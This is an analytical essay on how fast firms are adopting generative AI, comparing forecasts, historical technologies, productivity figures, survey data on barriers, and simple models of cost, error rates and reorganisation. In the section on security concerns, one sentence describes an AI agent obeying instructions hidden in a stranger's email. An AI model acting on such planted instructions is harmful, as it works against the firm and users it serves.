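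The most detailed forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025 that runs from that year to the arrival of AI far beyond human ability. It predicted that agents in mid-2025 would be "in practice unreliable" and that the best would cost hundreds of dollars a month, but that many companies would still fit them into their workflows. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the forecasters' own review, calls this broadly accurate and adds that coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than expected. So people who expected very fast progress had predicted both of Mark Cuban's complaints, unreliability and cost, ten months before he made them, but they didn't expect these problems to last.

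In the scenario's late 2026, AI takes some jobs and creates others, and the job market for junior software engineers is "in turmoil". Both claims hold up, though both are modest. About 2% of firms in the Census Bureau's survey said AI had reduced their employment, and about as many said AI had increased it. SIEPR cites research that found a notable fall in employment among early-career software developers. The leading company in the scenario also releases a version of its best model that is ten times cheaper. The nearest real equivalent is probably GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price.

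A much harder test comes in July 2027, when hiring of new programmers has "nearly stopped" in the scenario. The review estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and the authors raised their estimate to between 70% and 90% later in 2026. July 2027 is 27 months after publication, so hiring would nearly stop around October 2027 at 90% of the predicted pace, or in the autumn of 2028 at 65%. The percentages come mostly from benchmarks, computing power and revenue, though, and employers may not change their hiring at the same speed.

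### Forecasts of slow change

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published on 15 April 2025. They expect transformative effects to take place "on the timescale of decades". They separate invention (new methods, such as language models), innovation (products that use those methods) and adoption (the decision to use the products), and argue that each has its own speed. Models can therefore improve very quickly while firms change slowly.

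Only what people and firms do with AI can prove Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast wrong, so a better or worse model is hardly evidence about it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that readers who had come round to their view because GPT-5 was disappointing might not have understood it.

The essay gives no year for its forecast. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk from July, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is correct unless something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors. The original essay rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios without making this exception. If recursive self-improvement transforms the economy by 2030, the 2025 forecast will have failed, even though the 2026 version allows for it.

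Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, gave a number. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Total factor productivity is output relative to all the labour and capital that go into producing it. His calculation multiplies three estimates:

$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

About 20% of work is exposed to AI. Firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of that work within ten years, which cuts the cost of those tasks by 14.4% on average.

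The 23% is the weakest of the three figures, because it comes from Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision, and language models are much cheaper to adapt to a new task. Replacing it with 80% raises the total to 2.3%, or only about a quarter of a percentage point a year. Getting close to one point a year, the threshold for rapid change used here, would also require doubling the share of exposed work to 40% and the saving to about 30%. That is possible if agents come to do whole jobs. Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out any new science that AI makes possible, which could matter more than cheaper office work.

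| Forecast | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents join the workforce (Altman) | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Met |
| They materially change companies' output (Altman) | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed for companies in general |
| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs go, unemployment reaches 10–20% (Amodei) | May 2025 | May 2026 to May 2030 | Not yet due |
| Agents are unreliable and expensive, but many companies use them (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | Mid-2025 | Met |
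| AI takes some jobs and creates others (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | Late 2026 | Met |
| Hiring of new programmers nearly stops (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | July 2027 | Not yet due |
| Transformative effects take decades (Narayanan and Kapoor) | April 2025 | No date given | Not yet due |
| Productivity gain of at most 0.66% in ten years (Acemoglu) | 2024 | 2034 | Not yet due |

### Electricity, computers and the internet

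People have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) measures adoption from each technology's first mass-market product: the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995 and ChatGPT in November 2022. About 40% of working-age American adults were using generative AI after two years, compared with 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for the PC after three.

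Generative AI's lead over the PC looked smaller at work at first. In August 2024, 28% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and Bick, Blandin and Deming conclude that this was about as fast as the PC's adoption. Allen's figures show that it has since spread faster than the PC did, reaching 41% of workers in November 2025, three years after ChatGPT. The economist Alan Krueger found in 1993 that 25% of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, and 37% in 1989.

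Electricity spread far more slowly. Edison's first power stations opened in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly two more decades to reach half (Paul David, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, 1990).

| Technology | Start | Years later | Share | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 17 | Under 5% | Factories' mechanical power |
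| Electricity | 1882 | About 38 | 50% | Factories' mechanical power |
| Personal computer | 1981 | 3 | 25% | Workers who use a computer at work |
| Personal computer | 1981 | 8 | 37% | Workers who use a computer at work |
| Generative AI | 2022 | 3 | 41% | Workers who use it for their job |

The ranking holds with other start dates. If generative AI began in 2020, when OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3, it took about five and a half years to reach 41% of workers, which is still faster than the PC.

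A bigger problem is what the figures count. A worker who asks a chatbot one question counts the same as one who uses it all day, and trying a chatbot is free, whereas the cheapest IBM PC cost $1,565 in 1981. Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection to the comparison with PCs in their essay. Generative AI also runs on computers and networks that people already had, so some of the speed of its adoption is due to the PC and the internet.

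David's figure for electricity is a share of the power that factories used, so it measures how heavily they used electricity. The closest figure for AI is perhaps the 4% of a working week that executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey spent using it. On that very rough comparison, AI got as far in about three years as electricity did in 17. Electricity then took another two decades to go from 5% to half of factory power, and David's explanation for that delay is the part of this history most relevant to firms today.

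A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. The first owners to electrify often replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel and changed little else. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Few owners wanted to scrap a working factory to do this, so many waited until the old one wore out. Productivity in American manufacturing took off in the 1920s.

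Adding a chatbot to an existing workflow resembles replacing a factory's engine but keeping its belts. But a firm that redesigns its claims process doesn't have to demolish a building, and agents can write some of the new software, so there is no obvious reason for this second stage, redesign, to take twenty years again. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, from the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), gives less weight to any difference and calls the way people are adopting generative AI so normal that it is "boring even".

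### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a business can make it look less productive before it looks more productive. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) call this *The Productivity J-Curve* because the line on a chart dips and then climbs.

Suppose an insurer with 100 employees produces $20 million a year. It takes ten of them off claims for a year to write down rules, collect old cases and retrain colleagues. Output falls to $18 million while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 10%. Statisticians would have counted a $2 million machine as an investment, and they count software that a firm writes for itself, but they don't count retraining or a better way of organising the work. Two years later the ten are back on claims and the insurer produces $23 million with the same hours. Measured productivity is now 28% above its low point, and some of that rise is the return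 on the uncounted investment.

This effect can be large. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US total factor productivity in 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure after counting the unrecorded investment that accompanied computers and software.

The J-curve can also be used to explain away any disappointing productivity figure. But the dip only happens if firms are reorganising, and most aren't doing much of that yet. For the typical firm, light use of AI is a simpler explanation of flat productivity than hidden investment. The J-curve probably fits the minority of firms that use AI heavily much better.

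### What the productivity figures show

Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November. That is at the low end of its range over the past two years and about equal to the average since 1947. It is less than one percentage point above the 1.5% a year of 2007 to 2019, a weak period.

Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, sees no sign of AI in productivity growth and says it has brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology (Slashdot, *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says*, 2026). A long-running Stanford study of AI concluded in November that AI "is not yet paying its way" (Constantin, *Stanford AI100 report*, 2026).

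AI could easily have produced a useful gain in national productivity that is too small to identify in the figures. About 35% of American workers used generative AI in a given week in late 2025. If each of them saved 5% of their hours and did other work in that time, output per hour would be about 1.8% higher. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT, that is 0.6 points a year, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Acemoglu's predicted 0.07 points a year would be too small to detect. Investment in data centres makes any gain from using AI even harder to identify, because it adds to output whether or not the firms that rent the computers benefit from them.

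Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect larger productivity gains from AI over the next few years than they have seen so far. They predicted that it would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over three years, a little under half a percentage point a year, which would count as gradual here.

None of this evidence shows which view is right, because both predict much the same thing for now. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* points out that even Amodei's forecasts imply an early phase in which AI assists people, automates parts of jobs and reduces entry-level hiring. The two views disagree about whether AI will then stay in that role, as earlier technologies did, or go on to do nearly all work. Weak productivity growth in 2026 is therefore compatible with either. Results from the firms that have reorganised most would be more informative than the national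 average.

### Where forecasters stand now

Some forecasters now expect much faster change than they did before, mainly because of what AI has done in mathematics and in AI research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI is best at, where persistence and a wide knowledge of other fields help and a computer can check the result.

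Patel's evidence includes very heavy use of AI by the companies that develop it. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. In February, $300 a day had alarmed the hosts of the All-In Podcast.

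Patel doesn't think other businesses will follow automatically. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls it "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work, because current models are poor at learning on the job. His forecast for ordinary firms therefore depends on automated research fixing that weakness first.

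In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take the prospect of recursive self-improvement seriously, but still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's abilities do.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is between the two. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published on 27 November, he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

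The cautious answer in this debate is 2040, but that is only 18 years after ChatGPT's release, while electricity took about 38 years to supply half the power in American factories. The 2040 date is also compatible with gradual adoption up to 2029. Both men made predictions for 2027 that are easier to check. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, and robots that fold laundry about as fast as people do.

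## Do unreliability and cost explain the pace, and could it change suddenly?

Inconsistent outputs and inference costs could explain why adoption is wide but shallow, but so could several other causes. If one of these two obstacles sets the pace, firms should adopt AI faster when that obstacle shrinks, and use AI most where the obstacle matters least. Token prices fell far enough in late 2026 to test this for cost.

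### What the price cuts did

The price cuts did not bring a rush of new adopters. OpenAI cut Luna's prices by 80% on 30 July, and the adoption rate measured by Ramp then rose by 0.66 percentage points in September and 1 point in October, roughly its average pace since March. Adoption sped up in the BTOS, but that began between May and July, before OpenAI's cut.

Adoption among Ramp's customers grew faster when tokens cost more. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* put the rate at 45% in November 2025. The rate reached about 50% by March 2026, when the average token price was close to its peak. Ramp linked an earlier surge in 2025 to a big improvement in the models and said further technical gains could start another. Firms therefore seem to respond more to AI's capabilities than to token prices, but the two are hard to separate because the average price also rises when customers choose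 better models.

Price is unlikely to be an obstacle for the median firm. In October it spent $16.32 per employee, which equals about 27 minutes of pay at $36 an hour. Fortune reports that Citadel Securities, a trading firm, sees a split between the most advanced AI, which a few technology-heavy firms can afford, and the "everyday" AI that everybody else uses. A firm that starts with a $20 subscription doesn't pay by the token, so cheaper tokens don't make it cheaper to start. The price cuts are therefore a poor test of whether cost slows adoption, though a better test of whether it limits how much firms use AI.

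The evidence on depth of adoption is slightly more favourable to the cost argument. According to Kharazian's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, the median firm spent $11.95 per employee in July. Its spending rose 37% in three months while token prices were falling. But the rise is only $4.37 per employee a month, about the cost of one more $20 subscription for every five employees.

Three months may also be too short for lower prices to speed up adoption. A firm that decided in August to automate its claims processing would still be collecting test cases in October, and many companies set their budgets once a year. If token prices stay this low and adoption is no faster by mid-2027, testing and budgeting delays are unlikely to be the reason.

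Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* finds, however, that the biggest spenders' AI costs jump by 50% or more in about one month in four. According to Phillips, these companies have slowed their spending the most. They seem to have saved mainly by changing models. Ramp reports that the most advanced models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% soon afterwards, and that businesses restricting them said standard models still worked very well. For these firms, cost affects which model they use much more than whether they use AI.

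### Where mistakes are cheap

If unreliability sets the pace, firms should use AI most where they can easily catch errors. Coding fits this pattern, since programmers can check code by running it, and engineering accounts for most of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. But programmers also work with digital files, tend to like new tools and rarely need a regulator's approval. Coding would therefore also lead if data, skills or regulation set the pace, so its lead doesn't show which explanation is right.

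Customer support is harder to explain, because its share of assignable spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October even though its errors are hard to detect. A wrong answer usually reaches the customer before anybody at the company sees it, and some customers never complain. But the estimates for Klarna suggest that most of these errors do little harm. Adoption probably depends on the expected loss, which is the chance of missing an error multiplied by the damage it does.

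Support is also the area most likely to show an effect of the price cuts. Cheaper tokens should matter most where the labour that AI replaces is cheap, and spending on support rose sharply in the months when prices fell. But models also improved in those months, and a few large customers could account for much of the rise.

The ranking of business functions by AI use in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* only partly fits the idea that unreliability slows adoption. As expected, use is low in production, distribution and sourcing, where a mistake can stop a delivery or leave a factory without parts, and highest in sales and marketing, where an employee can read an advertisement before publishing it. But strategy and business development ranks second, even though a firm may need years to discover that it followed bad strategic advice. Managers presumably use AI there because they treat its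 output as a suggestion.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) fits the prediction better. It reports the largest productivity gains in structured work whose output is easy to monitor. In the studies it cites, the gains were 50% in marketing output, 26% for software developers and 14–15% for customer-support staff. This order doesn't quite fit the prediction, because code is easier to test than marketing.

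### The reasons firms give

Most firms that don't plan to use AI say they have no use for it. The Census Bureau asked them why they did "not plan to use Artificial Intelligence (AI) during the next six months", as North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* records. In that state, 56.4% of firms had no such plans, almost the same as the national 56.2%. Smith (2026), in *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI*, gives their answers for the winter of 2025–26. Firms could choose several reasons, and multiplying by 56.4% gives the share of all firms in the state:

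| Reason | Firms with no plans to use AI | All firms |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 63% | 36% |
| Lack of knowledge about AI | 22% | 12% |
| Privacy or security | 22% | 12% |
| Technology not mature enough | 13% | 7% |
| Too expensive | 7% | 4% |
| Lack of skilled staff | 6% | 3% |

Even if no firm chose both reasons, only about 11% of all firms were avoiding AI because they considered it too immature or too expensive. When the bureau first asked these questions two years earlier, 81% of American firms with no plans to use AI said it did not apply to their business, and 7% mentioned a lack of knowledge. The newer figures cover only one state, but firms that still avoid AI seem more likely than before to have a specific doubt about it.

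The bureau put this question only to firms with no plans to use AI, so the answers help explain the adoption rate but not why a firm that uses AI for marketing doesn't let it pay invoices. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) is a better source for that because it asked 9,251 businesses, including AI users, about barriers that limit their use. Of these businesses, 40% said AI was not relevant to them, 13.4% named privacy or cybersecurity, and 10.6% named cost.

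In Canada, information and cultural industries had both the highest share of businesses using AI (42.3%) and the highest share calling cost a barrier (23.6%). One would expect this if firms hardly notice the cost of AI until they use a lot of it.

Some British firms probably use little AI because they want little. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, found in June 2026 that 41% of businesses with at least ten employees had met no barriers to adopting AI. Cost had prevented or delayed adoption at 7% to 14% of businesses, depending on their size. Yet only 10% of the businesses that used AI used it extensively.

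None of these surveys measures unreliability well. In December 2025 the Bank of Canada asked firms with no plans for AI, "What do you attribute this to?" The answer options, reproduced in *Survey Evidence on Firm AI Adoption and its Implications* (Chawla and Arnburg, 2026), covered staff, cost, data, regulation, incompatible systems, ethics and usefulness, but not wrong or inconsistent output. A manager who had caught a chatbot inventing facts would probably have chosen "AI is not useful to my firm". Most respondents chose that answer, although fewer than 100 firms can have been asked the question.

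### Unreliability under other names

Some firms that say AI is "not relevant" to them are right, as a hairdresser who works alone may be. But many firms change their minds quickly. The share of Canadian businesses with no plans to use AI fell from 66.7% to 52.7% in a year, according to HCAMag's *Canadian employers remain optimistic about 12-month outlook*. Few of those firms can have changed their line of business in that time, so either AI became more useful to them or they learned more about it. Software suppliers can also make the decision for a firm by adding AI to their products. In the Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026), a survey of 313 Texas executives, a company in personal and laundry services said it used AI because its point-of-sale system now included it.

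Poor data and old systems are partly a reliability problem. If two databases list different addresses for a customer, an experienced employee notices and calls the customer, while an agent may just pick one. A more reliable agent would need less data cleaned up beforehand. But a better model doesn't help if outside software can't connect to an old system. In the Bank of Canada's survey, incompatible systems ranked third among the reasons and poor data ranked last.

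The skills barrier is also partly a reliability problem, since AI systems' mistakes are the main reason firms need people who know when to distrust them. Lack of expertise was among the most common barriers in Britain, where it had delayed adoption at about 18% of businesses with 100 to 249 employees. This barrier may shrink even if models don't improve, since 62% of the firms that cited it were training staff, compared with 26% of those that reported no barriers.

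Companies may have two different security concerns about AI. One is sending customer records to an AI provider, which would remain a concern even if the model were perfectly accurate. The other is that an agent will obey instructions hidden in a stranger's email, which is a failure of the agent. Statistics Canada doesn't separate the two. It found that 30% of businesses with at least 100 employees named privacy or cybersecurity, compared with 11.6% of those with one to four. Larger firms generally have more data to lose and more to fear from a lawsuit.

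Regulation and liability matter partly because people expect errors. An insurer would worry less about who pays for an AI agent's mistakes if the agent made fewer than its own staff do. But a rule that requires a person to sign a document applies however good the model becomes. In the British survey, businesses name regulation less often than cost. In Canada, businesses name it most often in information industries (21.9%) and health care (17.6%).

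Of the other possible causes of gradual adoption, the need to reorganise has the least in common with unreliability. It was also missing from the Bank of Canada's list. In an MIT Sloan article, the researcher Kristina McElheran points out that very few people redesign their working week from scratch, and that firms have needed time to adjust to new technology ever since the steam engine. According to the ONS, better-managed firms are more likely to adopt AI. All firms can rent the same models at similar prices, so differences in management must account for some of the differences in adoption.

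### Would a perfect AI worker spread quickly?

In 2025, Dwarkesh Patel argued that slow uptake is evidence that AI lacks important abilities. Companies routinely hire people, even though new employees take months to train and may be bad at the job. An AI system with the abilities of a good employee could read the company's files in minutes, and the company could copy one that worked well. Patel reasoned that firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on such a system, so their modest spending shows that it does not exist yet. Narayanan and Kapoor think that organisations, laws and habits would slow the adoption of even much better models.

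Both views are compatible with slow adoption today, since neither side thinks that current AI can simply replace an employee. The two sides disagree about what would happen if it could. The closest evidence comes from work that AI already does well. Uber's engineers took up coding agents far faster than the company had budgeted for, and spending on AI for customer support grew rapidly within months. This favours Patel, although technology companies are probably the easiest places to introduce AI.

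Other evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Companies don't have to reorganise to replace GPT-4.1 with a newer model, yet Tepper says that many have not done it. In Texas, two-thirds of the executives surveyed said in May 2026 that their firm used AI, the same share as in December 2025, although agents had become able to finish much longer tasks in between. A survey of 313 people could easily miss a small increase in adoption, but not a large, sudden one.

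Patel's comparison with hiring leaves out the contracts, professional licences, references and negligence law that already let firms hire people quickly. A company that wanted an AI system to sign off its accounts would need equivalents that mostly don't exist. Somebody also has to decide what the new workers should do, and a company with 100 employees would struggle to find useful work for 1,000 more next month, even if they cost nothing.

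However, organisations can sometimes change quickly. Video calls had worked for years before 2020, but most offices made little use of them until the pandemic forced whole companies into remote work within weeks. Firms under enough pressure could reorganise around AI much faster than they have so far.

### One task at a time

Steady improvement in AI need not produce a steady rise in its use. Suppose that each task is a separate decision and that nobody reviews the output. In the notation of the earlier break-even formula, AI is cheaper than a person as long as a mistake costs less than

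$$L = \frac{W - I}{e - h}$$

With the earlier figures, the wage cost *W* is $30, inference *I* costs $1 and the person's error rate *h* is 2%. Suppose also that firms have equal numbers of tasks in which a mistake costs $10 to $100, $100 to $1,000, and so on up to $1 million. The AI's error rate *e* then determines how much of the work firms would hand over:

| AI's error rate | AI is cheaper if a mistake costs | Share of tasks |
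|---|---|---|
| 10% | Less than about $360 | 31% |
| 5% | Less than about $970 | 40% |
| 3% | Less than $2,900 | 49% |
| 2.5% | Less than $5,800 | 55% |
| 2% | Any amount | 100% |

Reducing the error rate from 10% to 2.5% adds 24 percentage points, and the last half-point reduction adds another 45. That last reduction is the most valuable because it makes AI as reliable as people, so the size of the loss from an error no longer matters.

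Real adoption would be smoother. Both error rates differ from task to task, so AI would catch up with accountants and claims handlers at different times. Firms would also want proof, but telling an error rate of 2% from one of 2.5% takes thousands of test cases, and few firms have that many old cases with known answers. A large company may also insist on a fixed standard. A commenter on the note by Kharazian and Stevens says that AT&T has nearly 500 agent workflows and gives each one more autonomy only when its accuracy passes the mid-to-high 90s. Each workflow may change abruptly when it passes, but if they pass at different times, the change across the company would look gradual.

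### When every step has to work

The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, published in 1993, is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. It describes work in which one weak step can ruin the whole product, so improving one step is worth little while another is still likely to fail. Automating some steps may likewise be worth little if a person has to stay involved until the last one works.

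Suppose a claims handler spends 20 minutes reading a file and then two minutes on each of ten steps, 40 minutes in all. If AI takes over nine of the steps, the handler still has to read the file to do the tenth, so the claim takes 22 minutes. Automating the first nine steps therefore saves 45% of the handler's time, and automating the tenth saves the other 55%. If AI masters one more step every three months, the first 45% takes 27 months and the rest takes only three more. The insurer's productivity would rise slowly and then jump, even though the AI improved at a steady rate.

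Few processes are this rigid, because firms can separate cases as well as steps. The insurer can automate every step of its simple claims while handlers keep doing the complicated ones. Klarna did this with its customers' questions. When a firm can sort its cases this way, the gains come earlier and more gradually. The O-ring pattern is more likely in work where every case needs some judgement, such as an audit or the design of a new product.

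However, many firms could automate the last step at the same time, because thousands of them rent the same few AI models. Factory owners switching to electricity, by contrast, had to buy and install their own motors. If a new model can do the one step that still needed people, it becomes available to all of these firms on the same day. Those that have automated the other nine steps could respond within weeks, while those that have automated none would still need to build the process. Much of the shallow use of AI in 2026 may therefore matter more as preparation than for what it saves now.

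### New firms

Competition from new firms could speed up change even if established companies never reorganise well, because new firms have no old routines to replace. Allen cites research that found that AI-related business formation rose suddenly in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. JPMorganChase found that 10% of small businesses founded in 2025 had adopted AI within six months, whereas those founded in 2019 took more than six years to reach the same share. But six years after 2019 is 2025, so both groups reached 10% at about the same time, and by this measure new firms are not far ahead of older ones.

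Ramp's spring report on business spending (2026) found that the top 25% of businesses by AI spending more than doubled their revenue between November 2022 and December 2025, while businesses that spent nothing on AI grew by 15%. The comparison is better than most because the two groups had grown at similar rates before ChatGPT, but a company whose sales are growing quickly can also afford more software.

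Customers can pressure firms to adopt AI before any new firm takes over a market. A Texas programming business told the Dallas Fed that it now charges less for projects, and that most customers already expect lower prices because programmers use AI. A rival that still writes all its code by hand has to match that price or lose work.

New firms alone probably won't transform most industries by early 2029. If firms built around AI had 1% of a market today and doubled their share every year, they would have less than 5% by then and about a third after five years. They would grow even more slowly in insurance or banking, where newcomers need capital and a licence. Their main effect before 2029 is likely to be on established companies, which may reorganise sooner for fear of losing customers.

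### Early signs

The possible paths would look different at the start:

| Path | What to look for |
|---|---|
| One task at a time | Firms extend AI from support and marketing to finance and purchasing, roughly in order of what a mistake costs. The share of cases that people review falls by a few points at a time. |
| Late and all at once | Firms automate most steps of a process and save little. After a new model arrives, many of them stop reviewing within months, and Sunday's share of token use rises towards one-seventh. |
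| New firms lead | Young companies sell at much lower prices or with far fewer employees, and older rivals lose customers before their own use of AI deepens. |
| Organisations set the pace | AI matches people's error rates in some kind of work, and most firms still don't use it there two years later. |

The growth of AI use in customer support after coding looks most like the first path. The second would be the hardest to recognise in advance, because a project one step short of working saves about as little as one that will never work.
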